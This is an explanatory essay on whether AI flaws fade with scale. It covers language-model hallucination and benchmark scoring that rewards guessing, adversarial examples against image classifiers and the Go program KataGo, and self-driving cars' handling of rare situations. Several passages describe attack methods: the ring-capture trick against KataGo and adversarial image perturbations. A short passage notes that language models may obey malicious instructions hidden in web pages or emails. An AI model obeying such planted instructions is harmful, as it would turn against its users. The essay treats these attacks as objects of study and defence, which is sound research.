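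The result covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose the training text contains a million reports of lunches, and half of them describe a lunch that no other report mentions. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that about half of any new reports would describe lunches missing from the training text. A calibrated model has to match this rate, so about half of the lunches it describes will be ones it never saw. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model has no way to distinguish the unseen lunches that really happened from the vastly larger number that are only imaginable.

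In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

S is the share of facts in the training text that appear exactly once, and M measures how far the model is from being calibrated. F is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, H is the number of false ones, and n is the number of training documents. For a perfectly calibrated model with an S of 50%, a million falsehoods for every fact and a million training documents, the rate is at least 49.3%.

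This is a much stronger argument for the structural view, because these errors are frequent and do not depend on the transformer. More data may not reduce them, since Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the collection grows.

But the theorem makes idealised assumptions: the training text contains no falsehoods, each document contains at most one fact, no unseen fact is much more likely than the others, and the model writes without a prompt. Errors in real training text would probably lead to more false statements. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, points out that this framework has no independent notion of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that is not in Wikipedia.

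Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. The formula subtracts M, so a developer can lower the rate with further training that makes the model less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for models to get arithmetic wrong or to invent references to books and articles, one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination, since most real publications appear in many places.

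### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that receive prompts and can say "I don't know". They compared writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. If using a calibrated model's probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid gets 10% of them wrong, the model will make errors at least about 20% of the time when it writes.

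They still hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for *base models*, which have only been pretrained. A program with a list of questions and answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would not be very useful, but it is a counterexample to the claim that every language model must make things up. On this account, errors are inevitable only if the model must always answer or if its developers train it only to predict text.

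Later training has reduced hallucination without ending it. Kalai and colleagues blame its persistence on the way developers score their models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Suppose two models answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets four right. Under ordinary scoring, the model that guesses scores higher, 64 to 60, despite making 36 false statements.

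They propose to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the examiner wants before the model answers. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, but that is a slip.)

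| Probability of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing scores better on average than answering "I don't know". With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the score of the guessing model in the example falls from 64 to 64 − 108 = −44, while the model that answers "I don't know" when unsure still scores 60.

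Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and says "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about the headline score would have dropped it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty.

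This is good evidence that ordinary tests discourage a method that works. It is weaker evidence that tests are the main reason models still hallucinate, because the experiment did not train any model under the new rule. When told about the rule, the models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but without the remedy all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in describing hallucination as a problem of incentives rather than a defect of its product.

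### Error rates in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that does allow models to decline. Its *net score* is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. On the original version, *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. The company then removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the revised version of October 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, but Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 on it, with 79% accuracy.

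These two figures imply that Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. With a penalty of 3, it would score about 43, while the four models of late 2025 scored below zero on SimpleQA with the same penalty. The comparison is rough because the questions differ. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would give Fable 5.2 a score of about −29, though it might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated the penalty.

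Artificial Analysis also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not answer correctly. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, but its hallucination rate is about 57% (12 out of 21). The lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, which is close to the best. On the original test, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had a rate of 1%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong, and possibly many it would get right. But the low rates show that language models can learn to decline, as Kalai and colleagues argued.

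### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four closely related ones, and each model answered every question six times.

The five best models got 96 to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to answer the same question correctly four times in a row, they scored 94 to 98%. On the strictest measure, which required four correct answers to each of the four questions in a group (16 in total), they averaged 86%.

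Much of this drop comes from requiring every try to be correct. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because the errors cluster on certain questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, makes almost all of its errors on the same questions each time. It gets 97.8% of the 544 questions right on one try and 97.5% right on four tries in a row, and it consistently fails about a dozen. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to such consistent failures and half to answers that change from one try to the next.

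The steady failures look odd from a human point of view. In most groups where one of the stronger models made mistakes, it had trouble with only one of the four questions and got the other three right every time. If it lacked the skill altogether, it should have failed several. Models from different companies also tend to fail the same question, as 15 of the 18 models did in one group about spatial relationships. This suggests a shared cause, which could just as easily be training data as design.

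About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Extra reasoning helps much less with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more, its score on the strictest measure rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% for vision questions. Similarly, models copied Levental's grids much better from text than from pictures.

The exam doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable than models. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly in one try, which was lower than the best models' scores, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed every question that more than one of four people missed. Nobody asked the same people each question 16 times, so their consistency is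 unknown.

### Built in or shrinking

Gary Marcus has argued for many years that hallucination is built into language models. He thinks they learn which words tend to go together but have no separate store of facts to check a sentence against, so they will keep making things up until developers add one. Developers reply that the problem is shrinking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that spelling errors disappear with scale because spelling follows consistent patterns, but that rare, arbitrary facts will cause errors in pretraining. It says later training should ideally remove these errors but has not fully succeeded.

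The rise in net scores supports the developers, especially since the questions became harder over the same period. The results of successive models on *Humanity's First Exam* also support them. On the strictest measure, scores rose from 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for Fable 5.2, and from 83% for GPT-6 Astra to 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions before any of these models came out, so the newer ones had no special advantage.

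Marcus can point to Kalai and Vempala's theorem and to Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of 57%. The steady failures on pictures, which more reasoning barely reduces, also fit his view better than the developers'. These are moderate error rates on difficult or specially chosen questions, but they matter more when a model has to complete a long task without help, where LeCun has argued that errors accumulate.

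Neither position predicts a particular error rate. A falling rate doesn't refute Marcus unless he says how low it can go, and OpenAI doesn't expect accuracy to reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer. The two sides disagree about whether a language model can tell when it is guessing. There is fairly good evidence that it can, at least in part. Before GPT-4's later training, the probabilities it gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were correct. Comparing two answers from the same model to the same question also catches many errors, because invented answers vary more than remembered ones.

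This makes the strongest form of Marcus's claim hard to defend, because the network already contains some of the information needed to avoid a false statement. It is less clear that developers can make full use of that information without losing some valid output. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis and colleagues, showing that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that declines to answer more often will make fewer false statements, but it may also withhold correct answers.

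## Adversarial examples: small changes that fool trained networks

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained system get it wrong, often with changes too small for people to notice. Researchers have worked on this weakness since 2013, so it is a good test of whether time and scale remove a known flaw.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched by computer for a very small change that would make the network mislabel each one. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of examples, a leading network of the time labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich".

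Random noise did far less harm than targeted changes. A network still got about half of a set of handwritten digits right under noise so heavy that they were hardly readable, but it got none right after targeted changes about a sixteenth as large. Some of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not limited to one model.

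### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks can be fooled because they are too simple in one respect, not because they are extremely complex, as early explanations held. The networks mostly add up weighted inputs. Suppose a unit has n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. If someone changes every input by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n. Changes in random directions mostly cancel out, and their typical effect grows only with the square root of n.

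With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.1, the effects are:

| Number of inputs | Every change in the harmful direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 3,072 (a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels) | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| 150,528 (a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels) | 105 | 0.27 |

This account is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the output of real networks is unusually non-linear in the directions that fool them, the opposite of what Goodfellow and colleagues assumed. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that purely linear classifiers are not always vulnerable to adversarial examples.

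Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that a large enough network can, in principle, compute a function that resists small changes. Ordinary training does not reward this resistance, but they hoped that better training methods would eventually produce it. The perceptron's limit was different because no suitable weights existed.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The main defence is *adversarial training*. At each step, the procedure alters the training images, within a set limit, to raise the network's error as much as it can, then adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the original labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the altered digits it still got wrong was 81%.

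Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a typical training step with this defence takes nine times the usual computation. The defence also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this loss is unavoidable in some tasks.

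In their example, a classifier has to choose between two labels. One strong feature indicates the right label 95% of the time, and many weak features, say 10,000, are each right only about 51% of the time. The average of the weak features is right more than 99% of the time because their errors cancel out. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature slightly can reverse the average, making it wrong more than 99% of the time. The same small shift has no effect on the strong feature.

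Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this task, a classifier's accuracy under attack is at most 19 times its ordinary error rate. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate under attack. More data would not help, because this trade-off comes from the task itself.

Real photographs may not work this way, and people seem to be both accurate and hard to fool. But in practice, networks built to resist attacks do tend to be less accurate. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The resistant networks were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. About half of the comparisons used only a similar design, but the exact matches gave much the same range, 4 to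 14 points.

### Real but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, claimed that photographs also contain weak features of this kind, faint patterns that people cannot see but that do correlate with particular labels. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, and an attacker can change the faint ones without visibly changing the picture.

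To test this, they altered each training image imperceptibly so that a trained network gave it a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new collection looked almost entirely mislabelled, with dogs marked as ships, for example. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original images.

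A little visible information might have leaked into the new labels, so a second version gave each category the label of one particular other category. Anything visible then pointed to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7%, which is hard to explain unless the faint patterns carry real information.

This would also explain why one altered image can fool several networks, because networks trained on similar pictures learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues call the weakness "a fundamental consequence of the dominant supervised learning paradigm", meaning that it is built into the goal of training. They accept that there may be other causes, and cite a researcher who built adversarial examples that do not use such patterns.

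*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a geometric explanation of why small changes fool networks. A small colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060. Those images fill nearly the whole space of possible images, so any picture of a dog or an aeroplane is very close to one that the network labels "cat". Across 18 networks, those whose categories varied in fewer ways resisted attacks better, although even the most resistant were still far above the 20 or so for real photographs. This correlation fits the explanation, but it does not show that shrinking the categories would remove the weakness.

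### Scores since 2013

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, these attacks can usually change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The true figure may be lower than the published one, because someone may find a stronger attack, as happened with many early defences.

The table combines results from Salvatore and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues and Bunzel with older leaderboard figures that *Auto-ART* (2026) lists.

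| Network | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 94.8% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.1% | 88.7% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | – |
| April 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| June 2024 | 75.3% | 93.6% |

When Bunzel reviewed the main public leaderboard in July 2026, 75.3% was still the record and the newest entry was from 2024. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the best network reached 62.1% under a stricter limit on the changes. The lack of new entries may partly reflect a loss of interest in an old benchmark. Research has continued, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports a gain of about five points on a small network.

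Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the April 2024 record, also studied how far scaling could go. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula like the one Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, however much computation developers use.

Three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 altered images that their best network had got wrong, and on average got about 64% right. If people also got right every image that the network did, they would score about 90.5% on the whole test, almost the same as the predicted ceiling. People seem to mislabel some images because some attacks on a resistant network change the picture so much that a horse, for instance, no longer looks like a horse. Without the 727 images that the team judged invalid, the network's score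 rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

The benchmark therefore makes the gap between networks and people look larger than it is. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching the human level by scaling alone would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many as their largest training run. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates so far, and three raters from the team are a small sample. Still, it would have to be too high by a huge factor for scaling alone to be practical. The team concluded that the field needs better algorithms, and the record of June 2024 did come from a new technique, applied after training to a network of the same size and design.

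Adding training data also helps slowly when the changes are visible. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on pictures with overlaid shapes, shifted colours and other changes. By their fitted trend, increasing the training set from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the share of successful attacks from about 36% to 23%. Using larger networks and carefully selected data helped more than adding data. Six people also tried one of the hardest kinds of alteration, and their accuracy stayed above 93%, though their task was easier, with ten categories.

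### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

The weakness also exists in the board game Go, where it seems much easier to remove because the best programs play far better than any person and an attacker can only make legal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, when KataGo ran at superhuman settings. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

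The opponent loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. More search did not solve the problem, as the opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, adding hand-made examples of the losing positions to its training. The improved program never lost to the original opponent. But after the opponent was retrained, using 8% as much computation as the defence, it won 92% of games.

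For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. A newly trained opponent then won 81% of games using less than 5% of the defender's computation. That opponent won 4% of games when KataGo searched eight times as many positions, but the attacker from the final round still won 42% against much deeper search. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design that processes a board or picture in small patches, with a transformer. The new program lost 78% of its games to a retrained opponent.

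These results are strong evidence against the idea that a system will stop making such blunders once it is good enough at its task. They also make it unlikely that a single architecture causes them. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that the programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, but they could not rule out a problem with deep learning in general.

The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. Because blocking any one known attack took little computation, Tseng and colleagues thought that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. Their attempt had used 18 times as much computation to find attacks as to defend against them, so faster ways to find attacks would help. They also suggested training against many different opponents, or updating the program while someone is attacking it.

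### People and perceptual illusions

People misperceive things too, so perhaps no visual system can be perfectly robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which images altered to fool ordinary networks also fooled people, but only when they were given little time to look. Images altered to fool networks that resist such changes can mislead people even when they have more time. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people agreed with machines' labels for adversarial images at rates well above chance.

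The comparison somewhat favors people. Attackers can usually query a network as often as they like, and in many tests can also inspect its weights. Nobody can search a person's brain for weak points this way. The 90.5% estimate comes from images designed to fool a network, so it does not show how well people would do on images designed to fool people. Studies of single neurons in monkeys suggest that biological vision may be more fragile than it seems.

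Even with these allowances, the differences are large. Changes that people cannot see make an ordinary network fail on nearly every picture, whereas illusions that fool people usually have to be specially designed or shown only briefly. People can also learn about an illusion and correct for it. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to teach novice Go players to defend against the ring attack, while KataGo kept losing to new variants after training on many examples.

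### Removing the weakness or managing it

Large language models have a related problem. They may follow malicious instructions hidden in the web pages or emails they read. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI warned that developers may never be able to block such instructions completely, and recommended reducing the risk with several safeguards. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research in which larger language models were not consistently harder to attack than smaller ones, although they gained more from defensive training.

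Structural critics can point out that the weakness has persisted through more than a decade of research, several architectures and an enormous increase in scale. Defenders of current methods can reply that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from zero to 75% with neural networks that still learn from examples. Both claims are true. They are evidence that scale alone will not solve the problem, but they don't settle whether better training will.

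Many uses do not require a complete solution. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Adding an equally good safeguard that fails independently lowers that chance to about 3%. However, two neural networks trained on similar data may not fail independently, because the same altered input often fools both. Layered protection is more reliable if some layers work differently, for example by limiting what the system can do or by requiring a person's approval for risky actions.

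## Self-driving cars and rare road situations

A self-driving car has to handle situations its developers never thought of, even when nobody is trying to fool it. From about 2015 to 2020, carmakers and technology companies promised that such cars were a few years away. Critics doubted that learning from examples could prepare a car for the rarest situations. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities, but they arrived years late and with restrictions that the boldest promises had not included.

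### Promises and what was on the road

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in October 2015 that fully autonomous cars were about three years away. Two months later he cut this to two years (Electrek, 2015). The goal was a car that could drive on any road in any condition (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). In January 2016 he tweeted that he expected that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York (Fortune, 2016). He was still optimistic in 2019 (Newcomb, 2019, *Tesla's Self-Driving Cars Are Almost Ready to Pick You Up*).

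Older carmakers were nearly as confident. In a press release that Electrek (2016) reprinted, Ford said it would have a high-volume driverless vehicle for ride-sharing in 2021. BMW and Volvo had the same target year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*.

| Prediction made | Company | What it promised | What was on the road by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | Driver assistance that needed an attentive person |
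| January 2016 | Tesla | A car that crosses the country alone by about 2018 | No such car |
| August 2016 | Ford, BMW, Volvo | Driverless cars in 2021 | None from these companies, and a small Waymo taxi service near Phoenix |
| February 2019 | Tesla | The technology for full self-driving by the end of 2019 | Driver assistance that needed an attentive person |

These companies had little experience to draw on. The 55 test cars in Google's project, which later became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, almost always with a trained operator ready to take over. Waymo did not report its first million miles with nobody at the wheel until February 2023 (Waymo, 2023).

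The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded a company that has sold tens of millions of cleaning robots, has kept a public record of such forecasts since 2018. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces twenty predictions that executives made around 2017. None of the eighteen due by the end of 2025 had come true.

### Why rare situations are hard

Most driving is repetitive, so a car can handle nearly every mile well and still not be ready. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a horse on a slip road, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. A car will meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. After 10 million miles, a fleet will have met only about 10% of the kinds. After 271 million miles, it will have met about 93%, but it will still meet a new kind about every 150,000 miles. These numbers are invented, but they show why more driving helps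 without ever quite covering every situation. Language models have a similar problem with facts that appear only once in their training text.

People also meet situations they have never seen before, and usually manage. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) argued that they do so with *top-down* reasoning, and that machine learning fundamentally lacks it. Top-down reasoning uses expectations to fill in what is missing from the picture that *bottom-up* reasoning builds from the senses. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver infers where the rest must be from the part still visible. When a branch hides half of a stop sign, the driver still knows what it is.

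Cummings sorted driving into four levels of increasing uncertainty. Staying in a lane is a skill, and stopping at a clearly visible stop sign means following a rule. Recognising a half-hidden stop sign takes knowledge, and dealing with several contradictory signs takes expertise. She thought machine learning could do well at the lowest level if the sensors were reliable, but that the upper levels needed top-down reasoning.

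One of her examples is a 2017 collision in Las Vegas. A lorry backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle, and the lorry's driver expected the shuttle to make room, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for this. The example is not ideal, because the shuttle was also unable to reverse, and better reasoning would not have changed that.

Engineers usually respond to such failures by collecting more examples. Cummings called this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering", because every new sensor and every new condition requires more data. She also rejected combining neural networks with symbolic rules, which Marcus and others favour, because she thought neither could handle much uncertainty. She concluded that AI should not run safety-critical systems without significant human oversight.

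Cummings also used NASA's nine-level scale of technological readiness. A technology reaches level 6 when a prototype works in a relevant environment, and level 7 when its final form works in a realistic one. She put self-driving cars at level 6, because the impressive demonstrations in Arizona and California avoided snow, heavy rain and badly marked roads. However, what counts as a realistic environment depends on the product. It includes snow for a car that people can take anywhere, but not for a taxi service in Phoenix.

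### How many miles would prove a car safe

Even a car that handles rare situations well is hard to prove safe, because fatal crashes are rare too. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate of F per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than people, n must be large enough that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

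(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. This is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. By the same reasoning, a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two would need about 578 million. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles.

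Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. By their estimates, comparing injury rates would take fewer miles than comparing death rates, because injuries are about 70 times as common. A fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it is no worse than people, and a fleet that is 20% safer than people would need about 161 million miles to show that it is safer.

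### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. At its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, it must have passed RAND's 275 million in July. RAND's test also requires that there be no deaths in those miles, and Waymo's published comparison doesn't show whether that is true, because it counts deaths and serious injuries together. But the company now has enough miles for a good comparison of injuries.

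| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury at an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The expected numbers are for people driving the same distance in the same areas. The comparison doesn't account for who was at fault, which may explain the smaller improvement in the last row, since a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

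Waymo compiled the figures itself, but it has to report these crashes to the federal government, and its methods have passed peer review. The human injury rate is adjusted upward for crashes that people never report. Without this adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A more serious limitation is that the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers and exclude freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The data are therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate, but much weaker evidence of how they would compare with a sober, attentive driver in a new car, or how they would do on an unfamiliar country road.

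Waymo operated in five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025. By September 2026 it was in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California in September. Bloomberg estimated that a little under 60% of the fleet was in California, according to *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026). If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total was roughly 600,000 rides a week.

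Waymo's American rivals were far behind when Brooks reviewed them in January 2026. Amazon's Zoox offered free rides to approved users in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, in vehicles without a steering wheel. Tesla's taxi service in Austin had started with 30 cars, and an employee still sat in the front seat of each one to intervene if needed. The service had reported at least seven accidents by October 2025. In China, Baidu and other companies run driverless taxis.

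### Failures and suspensions

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, although a human supervisor was on board. Cruise later became the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and the company was not fully open about the incident. Cruise stopped operating late that year, and its owner, General Motors, closed it in December 2024. The authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets partly because they caused traffic jams and obstructed emergency services, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024).

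Waymo's best-documented failure involved a fairly simple rule. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, which is correct, and its cars got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked busy intersections until Waymo paused the service.

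This shows a weakness in relying on people for rare cases. A small remote staff can help a large fleet if the cars run into trouble at different times, but not if hundreds need help at once. Waymo's solution was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they would need fewer confirmations. That looks a lot like the case-by-case repair Cummings described, though it may well work.

Brooks notes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo stopped using freeways on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents, and that its cars contributed to an hours-long traffic jam in San Francisco on 4 July. Waymo began restoring freeway service at the end of July. Collisions in California fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which Hubbard has comparable data.

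### Maps, sensors and remote help

Detailed maps help with some of Cummings's hardest cases. If the map already shows a stop sign and the position of each lane, the car has much less to infer when a branch hides the sign or snow covers the lanes. The map tells the car what to expect, which Cummings thought only top-down reasoning could do, but it works only for things that someone has mapped and that have not changed since.

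Waymo also combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Cummings mentions that a vision system may fail to recognise a motorcycle lying on its side. A car with lidar can still detect something solid in the road and stop without knowing what it is. The learned models have also become much larger since 2020, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the maps and sensors.

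Remote workers handle some of the remaining cases. They can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, but they don't steer. Brooks wrote in January that cars were believed to need such help every few miles. Hubbard's data for California show about one stop for remote help every 200 miles (4.9 per 1,000 miles). These figures may leave out requests cars make while moving, but help still seems rarer than Brooks thought. The rate did not improve between the second and third quarters of 2026. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

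Driving in snow is still mostly untested. Denver, one of the cities where service opened in September, gets a lot of snow, but Waymo had only dozens of cars there at the start. Cost is another constraint, since Waymo's cars drove nearly 48% of their California miles in the third quarter without a passenger.

### Late success, or a different product

On the maturation view, the companies were right that the technology would work but wrong about when. These cars rely heavily on neural networks, and the service has expanded while keeping its safety record. Waymo (2025) reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians after 56.7 million miles, almost the same as the 93% after 271 million. Cummings's claim that such systems could not run without significant human oversight now looks too strong, unless one remote intervention every 200 miles counts as significant oversight.

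Others credit the added engineering. Brooks argues that companies have quietly redefined "self-driving" from a private car that goes anywhere to a taxi with people on call. Under the industry's definitions, a *level 4* car needs no human help within a set area and under set conditions, and a *level 5* car needs none anywhere. Brooks places Waymo slightly below level 4 because it relies on remote staff.

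His predictions are a useful check on both sides, but they are easier to satisfy than they look. Most are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they would still be correct if it never happened. He predicted that driverless taxis would reach ten major cities no earlier than 2025 and fifty no earlier than 2028. The first prediction has held up, and the second almost certainly will, since Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027 to prove it wrong.

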